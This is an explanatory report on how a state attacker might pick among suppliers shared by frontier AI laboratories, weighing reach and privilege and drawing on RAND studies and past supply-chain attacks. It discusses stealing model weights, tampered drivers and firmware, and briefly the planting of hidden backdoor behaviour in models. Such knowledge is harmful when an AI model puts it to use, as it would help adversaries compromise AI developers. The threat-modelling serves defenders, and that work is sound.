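# How a state attacker would rank the suppliers that AI laboratories share

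## The five kinds of shared supplier and what a state would want from them

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make only some of the hardware and software they use for training. They buy or rent chips, run them with the chipmaker's software, build on open-source code that outsiders maintain, and keep much of their own code on other companies' servers. A product or service that several laboratories rely on is a shared dependency. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that breaks into a supplier, or tampers with its product, to reach the supplier's customers.

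A state might attack through a shared supplier because a laboratory can defend itself against direct break-ins. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, advised laboratories to gather all copies of a model's weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people reach them and harden the interfaces through which anyone uses them. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run it. These steps close off ways in from outside, but the suppliers' products remain on the guarded machines because the laboratory installed them and, as good practice demands, keeps them up to date. The laboratory would therefore install a tampered update itself. The same update may also reach several laboratories in the same week, which a break-in at a single laboratory could not do.

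A state would probably not always choose to attack a supplier. In 2024 RAND judged it "currently not feasible" to protect internet-connected models against the most capable attackers, and a state that can break in directly does not need a supplier. Some suppliers are also large companies with strong defences. People may be easier to exploit than software, too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, drew on a workshop of 20 experts who consistently ranked human intelligence (bribing staff, planting them or simply getting them to talk) as their top concern. A state has the strongest reason to attack a supplier when a laboratory has already closed the direct routes, or when the state wants access to many laboratories.

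### Five suppliers in one training run

A training run is the long computation that produces a model's weights. An ordinary run involves all five kinds of supplier.

An engineer begins by sending a change in the training code to an online repository, where automatic tests check it. The repository and the testing service are both developer SaaS ("software as a service"), the online services that engineers use to store, build, test, monitor or discuss code. This category also includes the hosted tracker that plots the training run's progress and the chat service where colleagues discuss irregularities in the plot.

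The training run then needs machines. If the laboratory rents them, the cloud provider starts them through its control plane, the set of systems that also grants permissions and manages encryption keys for customers. During the run, the control plane determines, for example, which machines may read the training data and where they may save the partly trained model.

Firmware is software stored in a hardware component, such as the main board or a network card. It runs first when a server powers up, and it can keep running beneath the operating system. When a technician replaces a failed part in the middle of a run, firmware routinely checks the new part and brings the machine back up.

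The operating system needs a driver, software that connects it to hardware, to use the AI chips. When the training code calls for a large multiplication, the driver sets aside memory on the chip and passes the work to it. Part of the driver runs with the system's highest privileges.

The training code is built on a framework, which is open-source software that engineers use to build, train or serve models. PyTorch, the usual example, calculates how much each weight should change after each batch of data, and vLLM serves the finished model to users. Frameworks depend on many other packages. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use and counted their dependencies. They found 4,664 direct dependencies, 11,508 packages in all and about 392 million lines of code, or about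 240 packages for every project that an engineer deliberately chose. The stack is a composite, not any laboratory's actual inventory, so the figures give only a sense of scale.

The classes are groups of products, and one company may sell products in several of them. A chip maker ships firmware along with its driver, and Google runs both a cloud platform and a frontier laboratory.

### The attacker

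Most public discussion of states attacking AI laboratories goes back to RAND's 2024 framework. RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 held information-security or other senior posts at frontier AI companies, six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, and the rest were independent AI experts or specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and the published literature, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or possible ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. RAND included a vector if there was evidence of real-world success, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

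RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each stands for an operation of roughly a given size.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited expertise | days | $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | one capable professional | weeks | $10,000 | opportunistic professional hackers |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | months | $1 million | criminal syndicates; also insiders, with less money but more access |
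| OC4 | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | the top priorities of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so one state can appear in more than one row. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they want most. An attack on a supplier of AI laboratories would have to be among that handful or be carried out on the smaller OC4 budget. The budgets can mislead, however, because states reuse tools, people and footholds, and RAND pointed out that one more attack costs them much less than it would if they started from scratch.

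The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025 with members from laboratories, government and data-centre companies, adopted RAND's description of OC5 almost unchanged. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the level of protection meant to withstand OC5 operations. The group's preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people who work for years with up to $1 billion, backed by infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. This is a planning assumption for defenders, and nobody has shown that a state has used such a force against an AI laboratory.

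RAND listed three vectors under supply-chain attacks: the services and equipment an organisation uses, the code and infrastructure it incorporates into its own codebase, and vendors with access to its information. Drivers, firmware and cloud platforms fall mostly under services and equipment. Frameworks are incorporated code, and a company that hosts a laboratory's repositories both provides a service and holds the laboratory's information. RAND listed a related vector, deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, under attacks specific to AI.

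The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. These scores are of limited use for ranking suppliers. They apply to an average technology company with only the most common protections, and a frontier laboratory should be better protected. The experts' views on supply-chain attacks varied widely, and across all vectors they agreed less about the strongest attackers than about the weak ones, so the scores are least certain for a state that attacks through a supplier. Three vectors are also too few to separate five classes of supplier.

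In the later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts rated attacks through software suppliers, including the poisoning of open-source machine-learning components, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, down to the amateurs of OC1. Compromising hardware looked much harder for OC1 and OC2, since it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long operational presence. Many attackers besides states can therefore target frameworks, but far fewer can target hardware and the firmware that comes with it.

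### Four goals

A state's goals determine which supplier is worth attacking. Thiergart and colleagues treat a laboratory close to automating AI research as a primary case for SL5 protection, and argue that hostile states have strong reasons to acquire that capability or to keep their rivals from having it. Four more specific goals follow from this.

One aim is to copy model weights. The weights are the product of everything a laboratory spent on data, computing power and research, and a thief gets them without that expense. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To run a stolen model, the thief also needs enough computing power and a knowledge of its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. He can then use the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring.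 Stealing the weights is difficult because an attacker must reach a machine that holds them and then move terabytes of data out without being stopped by those monitoring the network.

A state might instead go after algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, and the code that implements them. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to the estimates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Some insights fit into a few lines of code, and participants in the workshop thought that even a transformative one could leak in conversation at a party. Insights are also spread across repositories, design documents, chat messages and people's heads, so a supplier that never handles a weights file may still see many of them.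 They are worth more to a state that has the chips, data and engineers to train its own models, because a stolen training method can improve every model it trains afterwards. Stolen weights give a state a single model, which it can run immediately.

Both kinds of stolen material lose value over time. New models replace old ones, and some insights give an advantage for only weeks before others find them independently. A third plausible goal is therefore lasting access to many laboratories, which a state would hold quietly until there was something worth taking. If Thiergart and colleagues are right about automated research, a foothold gained years earlier would be most valuable just when laboratories were guarding themselves hardest. It is clear enough from espionage in general that states value such patience, but the idea that any of them has planned this for AI laboratories is a guess.

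The remaining goal is sabotage or disruption, which can be quiet or open. Quiet sabotage corrupts training data or code so that a model performs worse than it should or has hidden behaviour its makers did not intend. It works only while nobody notices, and it is unproven whether an outsider could plant such behaviour in a frontier model. Open disruption stops the machines, perhaps during an international crisis. It needs secrecy only until it begins, but it usually destroys the access it depends on, so a state can hardly keep using the same supplier for both disruption and lasting access.

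### The public record on stolen weights

No theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. But RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak is known to be the work of a state.

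The lack of public reports of such attacks is weak evidence of safety. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But there would also be no reports if no state had yet thought model weights worth an operation of this kind, and public evidence cannot show which explanation is right.

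The campaigns that governments have described in public use distillation, which serves similar ends with fewer resources. A developer trains one model on another's answers, copying part of its ability without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 the White House accused China-based actors of doing this on a large scale, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the NSA (the American signals-intelligence agency), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, accused them of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of exchanges with variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware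 of the campaigns, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

These are one government's accusations, and they concern companies that sent questions to a product, but they are still relevant to the choice of supplier. A state that can get part of a model's ability by asking it questions has less reason to use a rare capability to steal that model. It has more reason to save that capability for what distillation cannot supply: the complete weights, unreleased models, the methods behind them, or the power to interfere.

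### How a state might choose

A state comparing suppliers would weigh four criteria: reach, privilege, likelihood of discovery and cost. Reach is the number of targeted laboratories in which a compromised product would run in a place that matters. Privilege is what the product can read, change or control where it runs. Likelihood of discovery includes dwell time, the period between an intrusion and its discovery. An attacker may lengthen dwell time by selective activation, which means delivering the compromised product to many customers but using it against only a chosen few. Cost includes burned capabilities, which are the flaws, tools, false identities and footholds that lose their value once defenders discover the attack. The best known of these are zero-days, software flaws that the supplier does not yet know of or has not yet fixed.

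How much each criterion matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants one laboratory's model weights can accept narrow reach, and one who plans an open shutdown cares little about dwell time after the first hour. No state has published its own ranking of these suppliers, so any ranking is an inference from public evidence, expert judgement and attacks that were eventually detected, and it misses the operations that nobody detected.

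## How many laboratories each supplier reaches

Accounts of supply-chain attacks use "affected" for three different groups: exposed customers, who use the supplier; infected customers, who install the compromised version of its product; and useful customers, who run that version near something the attacker wants. Only useful customers count towards a supplier's reach, so its customer list is a poor guide to how many laboratories it reaches.

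If a state tampers with a chip maker's driver, everyone who owns one of the maker's chips is exposed, including gamers and hospitals, but only customers who install the tampered release are infected. A laboratory that installs it only on a designer's workstation is infected, but this is of little use to an attacker who wants model weights, because the driver has to run on the machines that train or serve the model. The line between exposed and infected customers is less clear for cloud platforms and developer SaaS, because customers install nothing and so have no release to skip. An intruder in the provider's systems may be able to reach any customer.

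A breach at a supplier can expose a laboratory's data without bringing the attacker any closer to its model weights. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had taken data, including names and email addresses, from Mixpanel, a company whose analytics it used on the website for its API customers (developers who build on its models). Mixpanel's product ran nowhere near a model, so an attacker seeking weights would not count OpenAI among the laboratories that Mixpanel reaches.

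In *Attacker Target Selection* (2021), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes intruders who, in early 1994, were planting eavesdropping programs on computers to collect passwords. They favoured network segments run by internet providers, where far more passwords passed than at an ordinary site. Bellovin sees the later attacks on software suppliers as a continuation of this approach, because breaking into one company gets the attacker into thousands. But a state interested in frontier AI wants to get into only a handful of companies, so for this purpose a supplier's thousands of other customers don't count towards its reach.

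### Five laboratories and their suppliers

The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It draws on what these companies and their suppliers have announced, mostly in 2025 and 2026, though some entries on frameworks and servers go back to 2024. JAX is Google's open-source counterpart to PyTorch.

| Class | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Widest single supplier |
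|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip driver | NVIDIA; AMD and Broadcom under contract | NVIDIA, Google, Amazon | Google | NVIDIA, AMD, own chips | NVIDIA | NVIDIA: 4 |
| Cloud control plane | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave, Google | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Google, in-house | mostly in-house; also CoreWeave | mostly in-house | Google: 3, with its own laboratory |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch, JAX | JAX | PyTorch | JAX | PyTorch: 3; JAX: 3 |
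| Firmware | NVIDIA; others undisclosed | NVIDIA, Google, Amazon | Google's own designs | NVIDIA; own server designs | NVIDIA, Dell, Supermicro | NVIDIA: 4 |
| Developer SaaS | GitHub for public code | GitHub for public code | GitHub for public code; main repository in-house | GitHub for public code; main repository in-house | GitHub for public code | GitHub: 5 for public code, at most 3 for the main private code |

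The evidence is best for chips and clouds, because companies announce large contracts. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it divides its work among NVIDIA's chips and two AI chips designed by cloud companies, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, says they were trained on NVIDIA chips with PyTorch. Google said it built Gemini 3 Pro with TPUs and JAX. Anthropic's and xAI's statements about frameworks are from 2024, and either company may have changed its software since.

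The reach of firmware and developer SaaS suppliers is harder to measure, because few laboratories disclose who wrote the firmware on their network cards or which service runs their private tests. The firmware row therefore gives a minimum. Every NVIDIA chip carries NVIDIA firmware, so that firmware reaches at least the four laboratories that use the chips. Laboratories are known to use GitHub, the largest online code repository, only for the code they publish, which is the least useful code to steal.

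The framework row also understates reach, because PyTorch and JAX share some of the packages they depend on. JAX requires NumPy, a library for numerical work, and most PyTorch projects use it, so it presumably runs at all five laboratories. The reference stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured contains thousands of packages that came in as dependencies of other software, and a few of those may reach further than any well-known product. All five laboratories could fail together because of a package that none of them deliberately chose. In a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call this "common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations".

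### Where reach is less than it looks

The four laboratories NVIDIA supplies depend on it to different degrees. xAI has built its large clusters on NVIDIA chips, so an attack that stopped those chips would stop most of its work. Anthropic could continue on TPUs and Trainium, after some disruption and with less capacity. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, so an attack through an NVIDIA driver would not reach that training, although Google rents NVIDIA chips to its cloud customers and may use some itself.

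Using more than one chip supplier protects a laboratory less against theft than against disruption. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it serves Claude on NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips. A machine needs a model's weights to serve it, so copies of Claude's weights are on all three kinds of hardware. An attacker would have to deal with all three suppliers to halt Anthropic's work, but might need only one to copy the weights. A second source of chips therefore reduces a supplier's reach for disruption, but may leave its reach for theft unchanged or even increase it.

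Likewise, when a developer divides its work among several cloud providers, an intruder at one of them sees only what the developer placed there. If the developer trains its next model on one cloud and serves customers from another, an intruder at the second is poorly placed to corrupt the training, but that cloud may still hold the current model's weights. RAND advises keeping copies of the weights on a few guarded systems, which is hard to do when a laboratory uses several providers. To follow this advice, it would have to decide which of them may hold the weights.

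Frameworks lose reach because laboratories adapt the public versions to their own hardware and keep the results private. xAI described the software behind its first Grok model as a custom stack built on JAX and the programming language Rust. Google and Meta, which created JAX and PyTorch respectively, can build them from internal code instead of downloading the public release. Even a laboratory without its own version often stays on one exact release and changes it only after tests, so it would probably not install a tampered release that was online for only a few hours.

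The protection a private version gives depends on where the tampering happens. The laboratory still copies improvements from the public source code into its private version. If malicious code stays in the public source for months, the laboratory may copy that too and then keep it in a version that outsiders cannot inspect.

Part of the cloud row also does not apply to laboratories that own their data centres. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish internal infrastructure, such as a company's own cluster, from external infrastructure, such as rented computing, and observe that most production systems use both. Meta and xAI rely more on internal infrastructure. Their machines still need suppliers' drivers and firmware, but a cloud provider's control plane does not manage most of the important ones.

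### Where concentration has grown

AI laboratories have been spreading their work over more suppliers, so suppliers have been gaining laboratories as customers. Late in 2025, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, until then known chiefly as OpenAI's provider, and OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon, Anthropic's main provider. These deals make each laboratory less dependent on any one provider, but an attacker could now reach two frontier laboratories through either Microsoft or Amazon, where each previously gave access mainly to one.

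Acquisitions concentrate suppliers more directly. On September 3, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA said more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, which hosts over three million models. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) described the purchase as part of an effort to increase NVIDIA's control over the software and tools around AI. Rival chip makers AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had all invested in Hugging Face's most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). NVIDIA promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and keep working with other companies' chips and clouds. That promise addresses a worry about competition but not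 whether an intruder in one company could move into the other.

All five laboratories have published models or datasets on Hugging Face, so all five are exposed, though an attacker would probably find fewer of them useful. Closed models such as Claude and Gemini don't reach customers through the site, and the greater risk comes from researchers downloading other people's models to study them. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on the site that could run malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Whether such code would reach anything valuable depends on how well a laboratory separates experiments with outside models from its own training machines.

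A change of owner alone gives an attacker nothing, but if NVIDIA and Hugging Face come to share staff accounts, networks or the systems that build their software, one intrusion could lead to both the driver and the model hub. A buyer may also acquire an intrusion along with the company. This happened to the security company Avast when it bought Piriform, the maker of the Windows utility CCleaner, on July 18, 2017. Attackers had already put malicious code on Piriform's build server, the machine that assembles the finished program, some time between March 11 and July 4.

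### Three operations that reached many and used few

Piriform distributed the tampered CCleaner under Avast's ownership. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) reports that 2.27 million customers downloaded it. The code first collected each computer's name and lists of its installed and running programs. The attackers then sent a second malicious program to just 40 PCs, about one in 57,000, all at technology and telecommunications companies. Avast (2017) had earlier used a control server's logs to count 20 such machines in eight organisations.

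Even the 40 may overstate the number of useful customers. Avast found no evidence that any of them received a third program, and it could not tell how many of the machines, if any, the attackers meant to go further with. It found ShadowPad, a tool for controlling computers remotely, on four of Piriform's machines. Avast described a Chinese group known as Axiom as "likely" behind the attack and credited the security researcher Costin Raiu with first finding the connection. Since ShadowPad is believed to be Axiom's work, Avast took its presence as a clue that the CCleaner attackers had installed it. Intezer's *Evidence Aurora Operation Still Active* bases its attribution on a piece of code that Intezer had previously seen only in the tools of APT17, another name for much the same group. Groups can share or copy code, so "likely" seems about as strong a claim as this evidence supports.

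The ShadowHammer attackers chose their targets in advance. Between June and November 2018, they used the computer maker ASUS's own servers to distribute a tampered version of its update program, which comes installed on most ASUS computers. The code carried lists of addresses that identify individual network adapters, and it activated only on computers with a matching address. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that more than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's security software had installed the tampered version and estimates that the total may have exceeded a million. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives a figure of roughly 500,000. Tom's Hardware's *Asus Challenges Kaspersky's Operation ShadowHammer Numbers* reports that ASUS contested Kaspersky's numbers.

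Kaspersky extracted over 600 target addresses from the samples. They came from 14 different lists, which ranged from eight to 307 entries, and some addresses appeared on every list. The number of targeted machines may differ from the number of addresses. For example, one address belonged to a virtual adapter shared by every user of a certain VMware program, so the attackers paired it with a second address to avoid hitting the wrong person. The attackers infected about 95 machines per target address if there were 57,000 installations, or about 1,700 if there were a million.

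It is still unclear who owned those machines, and Kaspersky could not explain how the attackers had obtained the addresses. Kaspersky named no government and said that precise attribution was not available, but that evidence connected the operation to the earlier ShadowPad attacks and, through them, to BARIUM, a group that Microsoft had named in court documents.

In the 2025 Notepad++ operation, most users who could have received the malicious code never did. Notepad++ is a free text editor popular with programmers, and CPO Magazine puts its users at perhaps tens of millions. The attackers broke into the company that hosted its website, without changing the editor's source code. This let them redirect chosen users' update requests to their own server, while everyone else received the genuine program. The host later reported that the attackers had searched its customers specifically for the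 Notepad++ address, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*.

The attackers appear to have selected very few targets. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) describes attacks on about a dozen machines between July and October 2025. They belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT service provider in Vietnam. Nobody has published a total, and Kaspersky's count is a minimum because the company sees only computers that run its software, which the United States banned from sale in 2024. IMPO's *Defending Supply Chain Software Pipelines Against Nation-State Attacks* reports that Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, found further targets in the United States and Europe, some of them in software development.

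Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) attributes the operation with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, an espionage group that Rapid7 considers aligned with the Chinese state. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* reaches the same conclusion with moderate to high confidence, but it adds less than an independent investigation would because it relies largely on other companies' published findings. Reuters reported that China rejected the accusation and said its accusers had presented no facts.

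All three operations support treating reach separately from popularity. The attackers made no visible use of the great majority of exposed customers, and in the Notepad++ case they did not even infect them. They needed a supplier whose customers included the few people they wanted to target. A state that wants to attack five well-known laboratories already has its list of targets, as the ShadowHammer attackers did, and would gain no extra reach from Hugging Face's 18 million users. A little-known supplier with twenty customers would serve it just as well if those five laboratories were among them. The cases cannot show how often attackers choose such small suppliers, because attacks on popular programs have more potential witnesses and are more likely to become public.

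### What a further laboratory is worth

How much a state should care about a supplier's wide reach depends on how much each additional target adds to what the state has already stolen. A second laboratory's model weights add little, because a thief will use the better model for most purposes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best models of five laboratories are worth 100, 95, 90, 80 and 70 to a thief who has no other model. The leading models are often close in ability, as in this example. A thief who has the best model gains little from the second-best, and one who stole the second-best first would gain only about 5 from the best. The gain is rarely zero, because a second model may do some tasks better or show a different design.

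A supplier that reaches more laboratories also gives the attacker a better chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success among *n* laboratories is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 30 percent, the chance is 51 percent for two laboratories, 66 percent for three and 83 percent for five. The second laboratory adds 21 percentage points and the fifth only 7. In practice, later laboratories would add even less, because attempts through one supplier are not independent. If one laboratory discovers the tampering and warns the supplier, the others will probably remove it too.

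Once a state has stolen from one laboratory, a second laboratory's algorithmic insights should lose less of their value to overlap than its weights do. Laboratories discover many of the same methods, but each keeps some that the others lack, and a state that trains its own models can combine them.

For sabotage, each further laboratory may add as much as the one before. A state that wants to cause economic damage causes a separate loss with each laboratory it stops. If it wants to deprive a rival country of frontier AI, the later laboratories may even matter most. With the same invented numbers, stopping only the leader lowers the best working model from 100 to 95. Stopping the next three as well lowers it to 70, and stopping the last laboratory removes the remaining 70. An attack through NVIDIA's driver that stopped four laboratories but left Google running on its TPUs would do great harm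 but would not deprive the country of frontier AI.

The number of laboratories a supplier reaches matters for lasting access much as it does for sabotage, because nobody knows which laboratory will lead in three years. If all five were equally likely to lead, access to each additional laboratory would raise the attacker's chance of being inside the future leader by 20 percentage points.

A state that sabotages a widely used supplier may also harm its own companies, a risk that mostly doesn't arise with theft. Chinese developers train on NVIDIA chips and build with PyTorch, so indiscriminate sabotage through either would also damage Chinese laboratories. To avoid this, a Chinese operation would have to limit the harm to foreign targets, as the ShadowHammer attackers limited theirs to a preset list, or choose a supplier that Chinese developers don't use.

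## What access each supplier's product gives

An attacker who wants model weights would rather control NVIDIA's driver than GitHub, even though all five laboratories use GitHub and only four use the driver. The driver gives more privileged access because it runs on the machines that train the models, whereas the code that all five are known to keep on GitHub is already public.

Engineers often describe privilege in terms of depth. An ordinary program has the fewest rights on a computer, the operating system has more, and the firmware beneath it has the most. This works well for a single computer. But stealing a model, or staying inside a laboratory for years, takes several steps, and a deep position may help with one step and not with the next. Four questions cover the steps:

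1. Can the product read weights in use?
2. Can it change code or results?
3. Can it send data out?
4. Does it survive a reinstall?

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that sensitive data must be unencrypted while a chip works on it. A product that can read memory at that moment therefore gives access to the weights without a key. The power to change code or results matters most to a saboteur, who may not need to read or send anything.

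Whether an attacker can use a product to send data out depends partly on how much data there is. A hidden connection that carries one megabit a second would take about 93 days to send a terabyte of weights, about 11 hours to send five gigabytes of source code, and a fraction of a second to send a password. It would be almost useless for stealing weights but good enough for stealing algorithmic insights or credentials (the passwords and keys that let a person or program into a system).

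Defenders usually clean a suspect machine by wiping its disk and reinstalling everything. Malicious code survives if it sits somewhere the wipe does not reach, and it returns if the laboratory reinstalls the same tampered release. Stolen credentials keep working until they expire or someone revokes them, even if the machine they came from has been wiped.

Six published cases show what access suppliers' products have given to people who attacked or tested them. In the only one known to be a state operation, a group used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023 to read other people's email. Criminals carried out the TanStack attack of 2026, and researchers found the flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit and Microsoft's Entra ID before any known attack. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers who used a flaw in AMI's server firmware, and the person behind the PyTorch compromise of 2022 denied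 any malicious intent. The cases are therefore better evidence of the access these products give than of how states use it.

### Frameworks

A framework runs as an ordinary program, with the rights of whoever started it. Those rights are enough to read the weights, because a framework such as PyTorch holds them in memory while it calculates. A malicious package that the training program loads alongside PyTorch can usually read them there too.

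A tampered framework can change results just as directly. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing and Deploying AI Systems*, Smith and Ingram (2025), of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, argue that AI gives intruders aims beyond taking over machines and moving through networks, such as slowing an AI system down, flooding its output with false alarms or making it less accurate. They also cite academic work in which a model misbehaves only after its owner compresses it, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. The software around a framework often does this compression, so a saboteur who tampered with that software might not have to touch the training run. The academic work doesn't establish whether an outsider could do the same to a frontier model without anyone noticing.

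The PyTorch compromise had smaller effects. From December 25 to 30, 2022, people who installed the Linux version of PyTorch's "nightly" build, an automatic daily preview, could receive a malicious package in place of one of its components. According to PyTorch, the package collected the names of the machine and its user, the keys for logging in to other machines, up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and the machine's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords for other services. It sent them to an outside server. Users of the stable releases, which would include a laboratory that keeps to one tested release, were not affected.

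The package ignored any file of 99,999 bytes or more and could take at most about 100 megabytes from a home directory. A terabyte of weights is ten thousand times that size, so the package could not have stolen a frontier model, though it could have taken the keys to a machine that held one. According to the cloud-security company Wiz (2022), the package's creator said he had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Smith and Ingram still describe the case as an attack, and neither account connects it with a state.

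A compromised official release would also reach people who avoid previews, and it would look like any other update. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found errors in the automatic build system for TensorFlow, Google's older framework, that would have let an attacker produce malicious releases.

A tampered framework can send data out only if the machine it runs on already has an outside connection, because it lacks the rights to open one. Wiping the machine removes the framework, but the damage may last longer. The attacker keeps any stolen credentials, and reinstalling PyTorch does not repair a model that was trained with a tampered copy.

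### Drivers

Every program that uses an AI chip goes through the chip's driver, whichever framework it was built on. Because part of the driver runs with the system's highest privileges, a tampered driver could normally read the memory of any program on the machine and alter the work sent to the chip. It could also use the machine's network connection and switch off security software.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a companion to the driver, lets programs use NVIDIA chips from inside containers, which are sealed packages that keep programs on a shared machine apart. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that a program could use to get out of its container and gain root access, or unrestricted control, over the whole machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the entry in a Spanish public database of flaws, rates its severity at 9.0 out of 10 and lists higher privileges, tampering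 with data, disclosure of information and denial of service as possible consequences.

Cloud providers often place several customers on the same hardware. Çıtak (2025) warns in *A critical flaw in Nvidia's toolkit allows AI container escapes* that an attacker could have used the flaw to reach the data and models of other customers on a shared machine. Wiz describes the toolkit as the basis of many AI services at all the major cloud providers. A frontier laboratory is probably less exposed than a small customer, because it tends to rent whole servers for its large training runs and so doesn't share them with other customers.

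SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that researchers at Wiz demonstrated the flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin and won $30,000. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and gave full control of the machine only to an attacker who was already running a program on it. A state that had tampered with the toolkit or the driver at the source would have both a running program and full control from the start, because the laboratory would install the product with those rights.

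Hardware can limit what a driver sees, but current chips do so only partly. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can isolate their memory from the rest of the server. Thiergart and colleagues observe that this isolation, and the check on which code may run, depend on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the server's main processor that is closed to everything outside it, including the machine's main operating system. The AI chip doesn't control its own isolation, so a weakness in the main processor can undo it. Commercial designs of this kind also aren't designed to stop physical attacks.

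The arrangement protects better against a cloud provider than against a tampered driver. In NVIDIA's design, the customer's copy of the driver runs inside the protected environment and sets up the encrypted exchange with the chip. Software that the provider runs elsewhere on the server cannot read that exchange, but a tampered driver would run in the same protected environment as the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues want the chip itself to block the host's access to the chip's memory, even if the host has full privileges. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the chip would decrypt it. They cite Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that works without trusting the host processor. An attacker might still leak data by combining operations that are each permitted. In the draft, they suggest that firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, or that laboratories could run only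 larger blocks of code that they have checked as a whole. Chip makers need years to build such features into hardware, and a software update cannot add them to the chips laboratories already own.

Wiping the disk removes the driver, but an AI chip is useless without one, so the laboratory will install the same release again unless it has worked out that the driver was the problem.

### Firmware

If a laboratory does shut the driver out, it relies on the chip's firmware to enforce the separation. Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone who can modify this firmware can disable memory isolation, the encrypted data paths and attestation (how a chip proves what software it started with). Tampered firmware could therefore expose weights in use that a tampered driver could not reach, and could change the results of calculations.

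The draft's main safeguard is that a chip should accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. This is a good defence against outsiders but does much less against a state that has broken into the manufacturer, because a signature proves who signed the firmware, not that it is harmless. If the attacker got tampered code into the normal release process, the manufacturer would sign it like any other release.

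The published case concerns firmware in another part of the server, the baseboard management controller. This is a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators start, monitor and repair the server remotely, even when the main system is off. AMI makes software for these controllers called MegaRAC SPx. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC SPx that could let a remote attacker take control. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 10.0, the maximum. On June 25, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, on evidence that attackers were using it. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first management controller flaw in the catalogue.

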